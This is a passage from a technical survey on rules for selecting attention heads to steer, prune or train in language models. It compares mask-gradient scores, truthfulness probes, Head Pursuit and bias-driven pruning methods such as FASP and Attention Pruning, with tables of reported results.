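On both TruthfulQA and MQuAKE, the task's own heads did significantly better than another task's heads in every model. On TruthfulQA, using another task's heads lowered scores by up to 10 points, and in Llama 2-13B it could be worse than using random heads. On CLUTRR, the choice of heads made little difference. Yin and colleagues suggest that this task is easy enough to learn without the right heads, which fits with how well random heads do on it.

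The swaps are evidence against using one pruning score for every edit. A score based on the loss on ordinary text gives one list of heads per model, which can't be ideal for both TruthfulQA and MQuAKE if the two tasks need different heads. That list might still do better than one made for the wrong task, but Yin and colleagues did not test a general list.

### Training the heads that the mask gradient selects

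The five rules leave out the two scores that come directly from pruning, the mask-gradient score and L0 gates. No later study appears to have added both to a comparison like this one. The closest test of the mask gradient is slightly older than this comparison.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning*, trained a single BERT model on several tasks at once and used each task's loss to compute a separate set of mask-gradient scores. For each task, they then removed the 30% of heads with the highest scores, rather than the lowest as in pruning. The table shows accuracy on five tasks. The column for other tasks' top heads gives the average accuracy after removing the top heads of each of the other four tasks in turn.

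| Task | No heads removed | Random heads | Other tasks' top heads | Its own top heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 83.9 | 80.7 | 64.3 | 58.2 |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 87.6 | 85.4 | 74.0 | 69.4 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 90.3 | 85.1 | 66.4 | 57.5 |
| AG's News (topic of a news story) | 94.5 | 93.7 | 90.5 | 80.0 |
| SST-2 (sentiment of a film review) | 92.1 | 91.2 | 85.5 | 82.5 |

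Every task's score fell most when its own top heads were removed, but much of the drop also occurred when another task's top heads were removed. MNLI fell 25.7 points without its own top heads and an average of 19.6 without another task's, compared with 3.2 without random heads. The news task shared less with the others, falling 14.5 points without its own top heads and 4.0 without another task's. So the mask gradient selects some heads that many tasks need and others that matter mostly for one. The overlap was greater between more similar tasks.

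The separation between tasks seems to come mostly from fine-tuning. When Li, Wang and colleagues froze BERT and trained only its output layers on pairs of tasks, most of the separation disappeared. A pretrained model that hasn't been fine-tuned on the target tasks may therefore have less task-specific importance for a gradient score to measure.

They also used the score to choose which heads to train. During the last part of multi-task training, examples from each task updated only that task's highest-scoring attention heads, while everything outside attention trained as usual. This raised the average score on the GLUE benchmark by 0.76 points across five models. The largest gain was 3.6 points on CoLA, the grammaticality task.

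A comparison on BERT shows how much of this came from choosing the right heads. The restriction applied to 30% of heads per task during the last 10% of training.

| Training in the final phase | Average on GLUE development data |
|---|---|
| All heads | 82.64 ± 0.09 |
| Random 30% of heads per task | 82.71 ± 0.10 |
| Top 30% of heads per task | 83.41 ± 0.20 |

Nearly all of the gain here comes from the choice of heads, whereas in LoFiT that choice accounts for only about a tenth of the gain. This is probably because the starting points differ. LoFiT starts from a model that has never trained on the task, so almost any trained edit helps a lot. The baseline here has already had full training, so little can improve it further except better selection.

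Li, Wang and colleagues adapted the resulting models to classify sentiment in IMDB film reviews, using only four examples. Accuracy was 72.2% after ordinary multi-task training, 77.8% after training random heads and 80.5% after training the top heads. Training random heads therefore achieved 5.6 of the 8.3 points gained by training the top heads.

This is the best direct evidence that the mask gradient can find heads worth training. It doesn't necessarily apply to steering, because the training changes the heads' weights and is meant to improve performance on tasks the model is already learning. Li, Wang and colleagues compared the score only with random selection, so an ITI-style probe might have done just as well.

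### Related scores in later comparisons

The steering test closest to the mask gradient is in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), which studies how models respond to conflicting instructions. One of its scores is the dot product of a head's contribution and the gradient of the answer's log-probability. This is essentially the mask gradient of a behaviour, but computed separately for each token the head attends to.

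With the same steering method, choosing heads by the head-importance score or by direct logit attribution gave about the same results. Direct logit attribution counts only what a head adds straight to the final logits and ignores its effects through later layers. Steering a random half of the heads was substantially worse in every setting, and the model's output collapsed about 17 times as often. Steering the heads that direct logit attribution had rejected was worse still, and sometimes worse than not steering at all.

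A gradient score clearly beat random selection here, but it did no better than the score that takes less compute, although in principle it also captures a head's effect through later layers. The random set contained half the model's heads, so some of its poor results could come from steering many heads that are best left alone. This problem would be smaller with 3% of heads.

Two other studies use gradients with respect to the parameters they plan to train, instead of a mask. *Selective LoRA for Visual Tokens and Attention Heads* (2025) attaches a small trainable matrix to each head's value matrix and ranks heads with larger gradients on that matrix higher. This score is closer to measuring how much editing a head would help than how much the model depends on it now. It estimates how quickly the planned edit would lower the loss, so a head whose current output is useless can still score well.

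*Massive Redundancy in Gradient Transport Enables Sparse Online Learning* (2026) studies adapting a transformer through only some of its heads. Choosing the heads with the largest squared gradients gave 24.3 points more accuracy than choosing those with the smallest. It also beat choosing the heads with the most concentrated attention by an average of 18.9 points, though the margin ranged from 1.4 to 38.9 points over five seeds. Choosing by concentrated attention was no better than choosing at random. The gradient rankings for different tasks had a correlation of 0.78, but small changes near the cut-off still changed which heads were selected.

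Further training can also erase differences between rules. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026), the researchers replaced the attention of selected heads halfway through training and then continued training. Choosing heads by the gradients of queries and keys gave a final perplexity of 26.558, and choosing them by how much their attention varied gave 26.568. Combining the two rules gave slightly worse results. The researchers warn that a small effect from replacing one head doesn't necessarily predict the result of replacing many heads together and continuing to train.

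There is less evidence on gates. Lai and colleagues found that JoLA performed much better with its gates than without them, and they speculate that some heads are easier to modify without disrupting the model. But that experiment didn't compare the heads that gates choose with the heads another rule would choose.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) compares attention heads chosen by a learned mask with randomly chosen heads. The researchers inject a signal into a model's activations in some runs and study whether the model reports the position of the injection. They train the mask to pick a fixed number of heads, 2.8% to 4.2% of the total in three models, and copy those heads' outputs from a run with an injection into a run without one, or the other way round. On validation data, this changed the model's reports more than copying the outputs of the same number of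 random heads from the same layers.

This is a reasonably strict control, but the researchers trained the mask on the edit they were testing, so an L0 gate from pruning may not select the same heads. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) also trains its mask on the planned edit, in this case zeroing heads. The objective rewards the mask when zeroing heads makes the model prefer the right answer to a distractor, and a penalty keeps the number of zeroed heads low.

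### DEAL

Other recent selectors owe nothing to pruning. Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REAL*, argue that ITI's linear probes miss information because truthfulness may not be linearly separable in a head's output. Their method, which they called DEAL in an earlier version, scores each head in four steps:

1. Train a small autoencoder that compresses the head's output at the last token into a short sequence of codes, by default eight codes from a list of 32.
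2. While training it, pull the representations of true answers together and push them away from those of false answers.
3. Train two small sequence models, one on the codes of true answers and the other on the codes of false ones. An answer's score is the difference between the log-likelihoods they give it.
4. Score the head by the probability that a random true answer gets a higher score than a random false one.

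This is a more flexible probe than ITI's, but it has the same weakness, which is that later layers may not use the information it finds. It selects very different heads, though. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its set of 48 heads barely overlapped with ITI's 48.

Zhan and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 20% over ITI on truthfulness, with a maximum of 81.5%. These percentages make the gains look larger than they are because ITI is sometimes a very weak baseline. On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-7B answered 39.5% of multiple-choice questions correctly without edits, 30.7% with ITI and 41.9% with DEAL. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the figures were 38.6%, 36.7% and 42.1%. DEAL therefore beat ITI by 11.1 and 5.4 points, but improved on the unedited models by only 2.3 and 3.6.

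DEAL also changes the edit slightly, scaling each head's offset by the head's score relative to the best head's, so the comparison with ITI doesn't isolate the effect of selection. The earlier version has no random-head control, which would have been especially informative on models where ITI does harm.

The scores are also sensitive to tuning. In Llama 2-7B, accuracy rose from 28.4% to 39.3% when Zhan and colleagues reduced the weight on step 2 from 1 to 0.001. That setting affects only the scores, which determine which heads get offsets and how strong the offsets are. Better scores can therefore raise accuracy by about 11 points with ITI's untrained offsets, whereas choosing heads with DEAL gained only about 1.3 to 1.5 points with LoFiT's trained offsets. Training the offsets seems to recover much of the accuracy lost to a poor choice of heads.

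Heads chosen on TruthfulQA also helped on other tasks. Steering them raised MQuAKE accuracy from 34.1% to 40.9% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 34.0% to 43.2% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This doesn't contradict LoFiT's swap test, because Zhan and colleagues compared steering these heads with leaving the model unedited, not with steering heads chosen for MQuAKE.

### Head Pursuit

In *Head Pursuit* (2025), Basile, Maiorca and colleagues choose heads by the words their outputs point towards. The last matrix in a language model has one row per token, and each row is a direction in the residual stream that raises the probability of its token. To find heads that deal with countries, for example, Basile and colleagues take the rows for country names and record what each head adds to the residual stream over many prompts. They then use those rows to approximate each head's outputs as closely as they can, adding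 one row at a time, usually for 50 steps. A head's score is the share of the variation in its outputs that the approximation explains.

Their usual edit flips the sign of the chosen heads' outputs. They compare it with flipping heads chosen by the logit lens, a simpler method that averages the scores a head's output gives to the target words. They also compare it with ten random sets of heads, each with as many heads in each layer as the chosen set but none of the same heads.

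In Mistral-7B, flipping eight heads noticeably reduced performance on trivia questions whose answers are countries, and reduced it less on other questions. Flipping the logit-lens heads reduced performance equally on both kinds of question, and flipping random heads had no significant effect. The margins were smaller for toxic text. The table shows the ratio of toxic responses after the edit to toxic responses before it.

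| Prompts and number of heads | Head Pursuit | Logit lens | Random heads (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts, 8 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.02 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, 16 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, 32 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 1.13 |
| TET, 8 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| TET, 16 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| TET, 32 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.95 |

Heads chosen by Head Pursuit or the logit lens both clearly beat random heads from the same layers, so the choice of heads matters, not just their depth. Head Pursuit's lead over the logit lens is less certain, because the logit lens did slightly better with eight heads on TET, a set of prompts engineered to provoke toxic answers.

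The same approach works on LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which describes images. Flipping 16 heads removed almost all colour words from its captions while keeping a standard measure of caption quality above 80% of its original value. Multiplying 32 chosen heads by 5 increased the frequency of words for colours, sentiments and quantities by more than 60% each.

Such a score probably works for this edit because flipping only rescales a head's existing output, and Head Pursuit scores that output by its direct path to the target words. The gradient of those words' log-probability with respect to a head's mask would also include the paths through later layers. That makes it the obvious alternative, but Basile and colleagues did not include it in these comparisons.

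They swapped lists of heads between image-classification tasks, and the results were less consistent than LoFiT's. Flipping the 16 heads chosen for traffic signs cut accuracy on traffic signs to 1% of its original value, whereas flipping heads chosen for other tasks left between 40% and 72%. But on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, flipping the heads chosen for MNIST left 28% of the original accuracy, while flipping those chosen for photographed house numbers left only 12%. On a texture task, flipping the task's own heads left 94%, while flipping heads chosen for satellite images left 86%. A high score for a concept therefore doesn't guarantee that a head is among the most effective ones to edit for that concept, even when the edit suits the score.

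## Removing heads ranked by their effect on social bias

The mask gradient can be derived for any differentiable quantity, including one the editor wants to reduce. Researchers have tried this most directly with social bias, such as a model's tendency to associate women with emotion or men with careers. They replace the language-modelling loss with a measure of bias, score each head by its effect on that measure, and remove the heads that seem to add the most bias.

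### Differentiating a bias measure

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Bias A-head?*, start from the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which looks for stereotypes in the vectors that a model's last layer produces for words. For a word $w$ such as "emotional", they compute

$$s(w) = \text{mean}_{f \in F} \cos(w, f) - \text{mean}_{m \in M} \cos(w, m)$$

where $F$ is a set of feminine words and $M$ a set of masculine ones. A positive value means that the model places $w$ closer to the feminine words. If $X$ contains words stereotypically linked to women and $Y$ words linked to men, the bias measure is

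$$B = \frac{\left|\text{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y)\right|}{\text{std}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w)}$$

BERT scores 1.35, so the averages of the two groups are 1.35 standard deviations apart. GPT-2 small scores only 0.351.

The bias score of a head is then $\partial B / \partial \xi_h$ at $\xi_h = 1$. Unlike the pruning score, it keeps its sign, which indicates whether removing the head should reduce the bias (positive) or increase it (negative). BERT was not trained to minimise SEAT, so there is no reason to expect these slopes to vanish as they do for the training loss.

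In BERT, 45 of the 144 heads have a positive score for gender bias. Most scores are near zero, and the few large ones are spread over many layers.

Yang and colleagues first checked these scores before editing any heads. They took 500 sentences containing a stereotype, such as "women are emotional", and swapped the gendered word. In the heads with positive scores, attention from "emotional" to the gendered word was significantly higher in the original sentences than in the swapped ones (p < 0.001). The other heads showed no significant difference. This suggests that the positive-scoring heads respond to stereotypes, though the test measured only their attention, not how their outputs affect later layers.

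### Masking three heads or forty-five

They then zeroed heads in BERT and measured SEAT again, along with pseudo-perplexity, which reflects how well the model guesses each word when only that word is hidden.

| Heads zeroed | SEAT | Pseudo-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 4.09 |
| 3 with the highest bias scores | 1.21 | 4.16 |
| 3 with the lowest bias scores | 1.39 | 4.20 |
| 3 random heads | 1.36 | 4.13 |
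| All 45 with positive scores | 1.21 | 5.75 |
| 45 random heads | 1.46 | 5.80 |

The signs of the scores matched the effects of removing the heads. Zeroing the top three heads lowered the bias, zeroing the bottom three raised it, and zeroing three random heads did almost nothing. The effect is small, though, since the top three heads account for only about a tenth of the SEAT score. Yang and colleagues suggest that amplifying the heads with negative scores might reduce bias further, but they did not test this.

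Zeroing the other 42 heads with positive scores left SEAT at 1.21 and raised pseudo-perplexity to 5.75. If the slopes predicted the effect of removing many heads, SEAT would have fallen further with each one. The gradient seems to identify a few heads worth removing, but a positive score alone is a poor reason to remove a head.

Choosing heads by the gradient of SEAT and then evaluating them with SEAT is circular, as Alam (2026) notes in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a second metric, which measures how much more an adjective or topic word raises the probability of "she" in a sentence than the probability of "he". They tested three stereotypes, including the association of women with family and men with careers.

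| Heads zeroed | Career and family | Maths and arts | Science and arts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 1.23 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 1.39 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 1.38 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 30 | 1.23 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 1.31 | 1.06 | 0.33 |
| 45 | 1.57 | 0.99 | 0.62 |

Bias fell in most cases, which is evidence that the scores capture something beyond SEAT. But the best number of heads to remove differs for each stereotype, and career bias barely changes before it gets worse. The check starts at ten heads, so it doesn't cover the three-head edit that worked best in the main experiment. It also includes no comparison with removing random heads and no pseudo-perplexity results for these larger edits.

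### Scoring heads by the text a model writes

SEAT describes a model's internal vectors, and a model with a low SEAT score may still write biased text. Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-Aware Structured Pruning in Transformers*, therefore measure bias in the text itself. They prompt a model with sentences such as "I'm a trans girl", and a classifier rates the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1. If $T_s$ is the toxicity for group $s$ and $\bar{T}$ the average over groups, the bias is

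$$B = \sum_s |T_s - \bar{T}|$$

With toxicities of 0.6 and 0.8 for two groups, the bias is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

Backpropagation can't pass through the sampling of words, so this measure has no simple mask gradient. Zayed and colleagues instead remove one head at a time and record two numbers, the change in bias and the change in perplexity on Wikipedia text. Their method, FASP, uses the two scores in turn:

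1. Rank all heads by how much perplexity rises without them, and protect the top share $\gamma$.
2. Rank the remaining heads by how much bias falls without them.
3. Remove heads from the top of this second ranking until a share $\alpha$ of all the model's heads is gone.

Measuring each head's effect on bias takes a lot of computation. In *Attention Pruning* (Dasu, Rashid and colleagues, 2025), measuring the bias and perplexity of a single pruned version of Llama 2-7B took about 13 minutes on one graphics card. At that rate, scoring the model's 1,024 heads one at a time would take more than nine days.

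Zayed and colleagues compared FASP with several other ways of pruning between 2% and 20% of the heads in six models, from DistilGPT-2 to Llama 2-7B. Pruning by perplexity alone usually preserved language modelling best, but neither it nor pruning by the gradient of the ordinary loss consistently reduced gender bias. This would be expected if a head's effect on bias has little to do with its effect on the loss, because these methods would then remove some heads that add bias and some that reduce it.

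Pruning by bias alone gave the lowest bias in most cases, but often pushed perplexity beyond acceptable levels. FASP was the only method that consistently reduced bias while keeping perplexity fairly low. It lowered gender bias by 19% in DistilGPT-2, 19.5% in GPT-2, 39.5% and 34.7% in two sizes of GPT-Neo, 23% in GPT-J and 8% in Llama 2.

The best value of $\gamma$, the protected share of heads, was 0.3 in five of the six models. Zayed and colleagues infer from this that roughly 30% of heads are crucial for language modelling, which goes beyond the evidence. They chose $\gamma$ for the best balance between bias and perplexity, so its value also depends on where the biased heads are. For GPT-J and Llama 2, 0.3 was also the smallest value they tried.

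### Low bias from a broken model

A check on language quality is important for both bias measures in these pruning experiments, but especially for the toxicity measure. If an edit halves the toxicity of the text about every group, the measured bias also halves, even though the relative differences between groups stay the same. A broken model that produces random words can therefore score as having very little bias, because random words are rarely toxic.

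Dasu and colleagues' comparison on the same six models contains an extreme example. They repeated FASP and the older pruning methods, and also removed random sets of up to 20% of heads, reporting the best result. Each cell shows gender bias, then perplexity.

| Model | Unpruned | Loss gradient | Best random set | FASP | Attention Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.428 / 65.3 | 0.389 / 93.6 | 0.333 / 100.7 | 0.310 / 78.2 | 0.288 / 74.9 |
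| GPT-2 | 0.402 / 43.6 | 0.382 / 45.2 | 0.292 / 56.3 | 0.270 / 58.1 | 0.255 / 52.1 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 0.399 / 35.6 | 0.335 / 50.9 | 0.168 / 54 million | 0.221 / 47.2 | 0.241 / 41.9 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 0.435 / 17.4 | 0.393 / 17.6 | 0.406 / 17.4 | 0.339 / 19.4 | 0.285 / 18.5 |
| GPT-J | 0.446 / 11.7 | 0.370 / 13.3 | 0.379 / 14.6 | 0.288 / 13.2 | 0.264 / 13.2 |
| Llama 2-7B | 0.400 / 6.8 | not run | 0.377 / 9.5 | 0.342 / 6.8 | 0.316 / 7.2 |

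The lowest bias in the table, 0.168, belongs to a version of GPT-Neo with a perplexity of 54 million, which can't produce meaningful text.

FASP's results are fairly convincing. It reached lower bias than loss-gradient pruning in all five models where Dasu and colleagues ran both. In Llama 2-7B, it lowered bias by about 15% with no measurable rise in perplexity, even though it removed 6% of the heads. The GPT-2 result is less convincing because the best random set of heads came close to FASP on bias and had slightly lower perplexity. Comparing FASP with the best of several random sets is a tougher test than comparing it with their average, but it doesn't show how often a random set would do as well as FASP.

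### Heads that work differently in combination

Zayed and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of removing several heads is not the sum of their separate effects. Dasu and colleagues built Attention Pruning to address this. They removed tens of thousands of random sets of heads from each model and measured the resulting bias and perplexity. They then trained two small neural networks to predict these numbers from the list of removed heads. Using the predictions, they searched for good sets with a procedure called simulated annealing, which checked almost 3,000 candidates per second for Llama 2-7B.

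In four of the six models, removing the heads chosen by Attention Pruning left both lower bias and lower perplexity than removing those chosen by FASP. In GPT-Neo 1.3B, for example, bias was 0.285 with Attention Pruning and 0.339 with FASP. This fits the idea that scoring heads individually misses useful combinations. However, Attention Pruning also weighs bias against perplexity throughout the search, whereas FASP applies a fixed cut-off first, so interactions between heads may not explain the whole gain. Collecting the measurements for one model and training the predictors took about 1,900 GPU-hours.

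### One bias or many

If the same heads carried every kind of social bias, an editor would only need to remove one set of heads. Zayed and colleagues found some support for this in three small models, where the effects of removing individual heads on gender, race, nationality and sexual-orientation bias were positively correlated. Correlations with religion bias were absent or slightly negative in some models. Pruning for gender bias also reduced the other biases in most cases. Dasu and colleagues found that it reduced race, nationality, sexual-orientation and age bias in all six models they tested.

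But these results could arise without shared "bias heads". If pruning makes a model's text less toxic overall, every bias computed from differences in toxicity will shrink. The most influential heads also overlap less across biases than one might expect. Zayed and colleagues listed the most influential 20% of GPT-2's heads for each of five biases, and found one head on all five lists and another on four. Five random lists of that length would have about one head on exactly four lists, so only the head on all five is surprising.

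*Breaking Down Bias* (2025) provides evidence against a general set of heads responsible for racial bias across contexts. Pruning heads or single neurons brought racial bias close to zero on average when they were chosen using data from the same context as the test. When they were chosen using financial decisions and the model was tested on commercial transactions, bias fell by only about 40%. Pruning neurons also worked better than pruning heads, which suggests that a whole head is a rather coarse unit for reducing bias.

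### ROBIN's gradient with respect to attention weights

Jahan's comparison of zeroing and subspace removal uses a method called ROBIN, whose score looks similar to the mask gradient but measures something else. Jahan takes pairs of sentences from WinoBias, a benchmark about pronouns and professions, that differ only in "he" and "she". For each sentence, the loss $L$ is the negative log-probability of the pronoun, and the score starts from the length of the gradient with respect to the head's attention weights:

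$$g_h = \left\lVert \frac{\partial L}{\partial A_h} \right\rVert$$

Since the head output is $z_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, the two gradients are related by

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \xi_h} = \sum_i z_i \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij} \frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{ij}}$$

The mask gradient multiplies each entry of $\partial L / \partial A_h$ by the corresponding attention weight and sums the results, so positive and negative terms can cancel. Jahan's score ignores the attention weights and the signs. A head can therefore score high even if removing it would barely change the loss, as long as changing where it attends would change the loss a lot.

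Jahan computes $g_h$ separately for the "he" and "she" sentences and averages the results, so the score also isn't the gradient of the bias. A head that raises the probability of both pronouns equally doesn't change the difference between them but still gets a high score. ROBIN therefore ranks heads by how sensitive pronoun prediction is to them, which is closer to measuring how much a task's loss depends on each head than to measuring bias.

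Jahan ranked heads by the average of $g_h$, by the average of $g_h^2$, and by the sum of the two after standardising them. Any two of these rankings have a correlation above 0.9, and their top-20 lists share 15 to 20 heads. This agreement is unsurprising because all three rankings come from the same values of $g_h$, and the average of $g_h^2$ is the square of the average of $g_h$ plus its variance. A very different score, such as the mask gradient of the bias itself, might still select different heads.

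The first two rankings were combined with zeroing and the third with subspace removal. The table shows results for twenty heads in the three models other than GPT-2. Each cell gives the WinoBias gap, which is 100 times the average difference between the two pronouns' probabilities, followed by perplexity (pseudo-perplexity for the two BERT models).

| Model | Unedited | Zeroing, average | Zeroing, squared average | Subspace removal, combined |
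|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 10.78 / 13.56 | 2.15 / 25.16 | 2.15 / 25.16 | 2.51 / 14.48 |
| BERT | 45.97 / 12.11 | 20.73 / 13.43 | 27.08 / 15.93 | 19.14 / 11.98 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 14.65 / 126.23 | 4.49 / 311.88 | 4.18 / 250.00 | 6.95 / 135.29 |

In DistilBERT, zeroing nearly doubled pseudo-perplexity, while subspace removal raised it by only 7% and reduced the gap almost as much. The kind of edit clearly mattered more there than the choice among the three scores. BERT is a partial exception, because a few heads can still matter a lot. Its two zeroing columns differ by more than 6 points in the gap, although their lists share at least 15 of 20 heads. Switching from the better one to subspace removal gains only 1.6 points.

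Twenty heads is also a large share of the smaller models. DistilBERT and DistilGPT-2 have only 72 heads each, so Jahan edited 28% of their heads, compared with 14% in BERT and GPT-2. Zeroing that many would probably do serious damage regardless of which heads were chosen. But the damage doesn't always grow with the number of heads. In GPT-2, zeroing twenty heads raised perplexity by 35%, while zeroing fewer raised it by up to eight times, so removing additional heads must have undone some of the harm.

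Like the toxicity measure, the WinoBias gap can shrink because a model gets worse. If "he" has a probability of 0.4 and "she" 0.2, the gap is 20. Halving both probabilities reduces the gap to 10, but the model still favours "he" by two to one. This effect may explain part of zeroing's apparent success in DistilBERT. It is less of a concern for subspace removal, which leaves general language modelling mostly intact, although that edit could still lower the probabilities the model assigns to pronouns specifically.

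Jahan used WinoBias to rank the heads, find the directions to remove and evaluate the result, and acknowledges that this could make the edit look better than it is. The only other bias benchmark was StereoSet, where a score of 50 means no preference between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. Subspace removal moved the overall score slightly further from 50 in all four models, for example from 54.75 to 55.75 in BERT. These changes are small, and StereoSet also covers race, religion and professions, but the results are not evidence that the edited models are less biased in general.

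Jahan did not include a random-head control or combine subspace removal with the other two rankings. Removing the same kind of subspace from twenty random heads might also have narrowed the gap, because the directions come from the difference between "he" and "she" sentences whichever heads are chosen. The experiment is therefore better evidence for removing subspaces than for choosing heads by this ranking.

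### Heads that a model needs and heads that add bias

In BERT, the biased heads as a group were about as necessary for language modelling as any others. Zeroing all 45 heads with positive bias scores raised pseudo-perplexity to 5.75, and zeroing 45 random heads raised it to 5.80. Ordinary pruning therefore can't be expected to make the model fairer by removing the biased heads, but they can be removed deliberately without ruining the model.

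In FASP's experiments, removing the heads ranked highest for bias damaged the model when no important heads were protected, but protecting the most important 30% left plenty of others whose removal reduced bias. Protecting a larger share generally lowered perplexity but increased bias, so some of the important heads do add bias. In GPT-Neo 1.3B, however, protecting fewer than 60% of heads did not reduce bias further. Zayed and colleagues suggest that by that point FASP had already removed every head that added bias.

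Jahan's results suggest that the two functions can also overlap within a single head. Removing four directions from a head's output preserved most of its contribution to language modelling, while zeroing the head did not. This kind of edit weakens the case for avoiding important heads.

When the edit is zeroing a head, a score based on the ordinary loss seems more useful for deciding which heads to leave alone than for deciding which to edit. The mask gradient could produce a list of protected heads like FASP's with much less computation, but Zayed and colleagues used it only as a rival pruning method, so its use for choosing protected heads remains untested.

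## Editing or removing heads that score as unimportant

FASP used each head's importance for language modelling to decide which heads to leave alone. An extension of that idea is to edit the lowest-ranked heads, which reverses the usual selection rule. There are two arguments for doing this.

The first reason to edit low-scoring heads is that it should cause fewer side effects. Overwriting a head destroys whatever it was doing, but if the loss barely depends on that head, performance drops little. This argument works for zeroing a head or replacing its output. It is weaker for adding an offset, which leaves the head's ordinary output in place and can have a large effect even if the head's mask score is zero. The lowest-scoring heads can also include interchangeable ones, which are not safe to overwrite together.

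The second argument is that a head that does little has spare capacity for a new function. This argument mostly applies when the model trains further after the edit, since the later layers of a frozen model can't learn to use a new kind of signal.

### Writing coreference into spare heads

Liu and Chen (2023), in *Picking the Underused Heads*, tried to use this spare capacity in BART-large, a model they trained to summarise chats. Chats are full of words like "he" and "it" that refer to something several turns earlier. Programs for coreference resolution can group all the mentions of one person or thing, and Liu and Chen wanted to give the summariser this information in three steps:

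1. Compute the mask-gradient score of every encoder head in a trained summariser. The rankings varied somewhat with the random seed and learning rate, so they averaged the scores over several runs.
2. Take the lowest-scoring head in each of six of the encoder's 12 layers.
3. Replace that head's attention weights with a fixed matrix that makes mentions of the same thing attend to each other.

The edit adds no parameters. A separate neural network for the coreference links would have added 10 million.

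Liu and Chen first checked the importance scores by pruning. Removing the highest-scoring heads from the trained model lowered ROUGE-L, a metric related to ROUGE-1, from 49.69 to 48.04, while removing the lowest-scoring heads lowered it only to 49.46. When they removed the lowest-scoring heads during fine-tuning instead, ROUGE-L was 49.73, so losing those heads did not reduce performance on this metric.

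For comparison, they put the same matrices into the heads whose attention already most resembled the coreference links. The two sets of heads didn't overlap. The full-link matrix spreads attention over a whole group of mentions, so each link is very weak in large groups. The adjacent-link matrix connects each mention only to its nearest neighbours. The table gives ROUGE-L scores.

| Heads that received the matrix | Full-link | Adjacent-link |
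|---|---|---|
| None | 49.69 | 49.69 |
| Heads that already resembled it | 50.25 | 50.12 |
| Lowest-scoring heads | 50.03 | 50.73 |

Editing the low-scoring heads gave the best result, a gain of about one point, but with the full-link matrix the other heads did slightly better. The differences are small and the variation across seeds isn't reported, so it is hard to say which rule for choosing heads is better. Liu and Chen also didn't try random heads or the highest-scoring heads. Their experiment shows that this edit can work in low-scoring heads, but other heads might work just as well.

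There is better evidence that the heads had spare capacity. Removing the edited heads from the best model lowered ROUGE-L from 50.73 to 48.60, below the score of the model without coreference information. The mask scores of these heads also rose a lot. Performance had come to depend on heads that were previously unnecessary, so a low score reflects a head's current use and is a poor guide to what it could do after training.

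### Protecting important heads during training

The side-effect argument also suggests a softer rule of training every head but changing the important ones less. Ke, Shao and colleagues did this in *Adapting a Language Model While Preserving its General Knowledge* (2023) while training RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on text from a single domain such as restaurant reviews or medical papers. They multiplied the training gradient at each head by $1 - I_h$, where $I_h$ is the head's mask-gradient score rescaled to between 0 and 1. They didn't have RoBERTa's original training data, so to compute the scores they replaced the usual loss with the difference between two runs on the same text with different random dropout.

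The models were then fine-tuned on one classification task per domain. The average score over six domains was 76.40 after ordinary domain training and 78.74 with the proposed method. When random importance scores replaced the method's own, the average was 76.43, which looks like strong support for the mask gradient.

However, most of the gain depends on also using the scores in an extra loss that contrasts the model's general knowledge with its full knowledge. Without that loss, protecting heads gave 77.11, 0.7 points more than ordinary training. Ke and colleagues write that random scores did worse than this simpler version on all datasets, but in their results random scores did better on three of the six.

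The rescaling is also odd, because it standardises the scores and then takes $I_h = |\tanh(s_h)|$, where $s_h$ is the number of standard deviations above or below the average. A head one standard deviation below the average gets 0.76, the same as a head one standard deviation above it. If the code follows the formula, the least important heads are protected too, and average heads change fastest. The experiment also measured performance only on the new domains, so it doesn't show directly that the model kept its general knowledge. *Continual Pre-training of Language Models* (2023) extends the method to a sequence of domains by accumulating the importance scores from earlier ones.

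Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking and Partitioning of Attention Heads for Sparse and Continual Reinforcement Learning*, provide evidence against training low-scoring heads. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to train half the attention heads in two Qwen3 models on maths, instruction-following and coding. They ranked heads by the length of the loss gradient with respect to each head's weights. Averaged over their 12 combinations of model and test, accuracy was:

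| Heads trained | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 45.8 |
| Bottom 50% | 48.8 |
| Random 50% | 50.5 |
| Top 50% | 53.4 |

The top half beat the bottom half in all 12 tests and the random half in nine. But this score, like others based on the gradients of the weights to be trained, doesn't measure how much the model currently relies on a head, so pruning would not necessarily remove the bottom half.

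Shi and colleagues also derive a result that helps reconcile the two rules. Suppose a model has learned task A and now trains a set of heads $S$ on task B. Let $G_A$ and $G_B$ be the lengths of the two tasks' gradients with respect to the weights of those heads. For very small training steps, the loss on B falls at a rate of $G_B^2$, while the loss on A changes at a rate of at most $G_A G_B$. If $G_B$ is 1 for two sets of heads, but $G_A$ is 0.1 for the first and 1 for the second, both sets learn B equally fast at first, but the maximum rate at which the loss on A can rise is a tenth as high for the first set. An editor should therefore look for heads that matter a lot for the new task but little for what the model must keep. Shi and colleagues also found in experiments that giving each task its own heads reduced forgetting.

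### Removing spare heads to reduce memorisation

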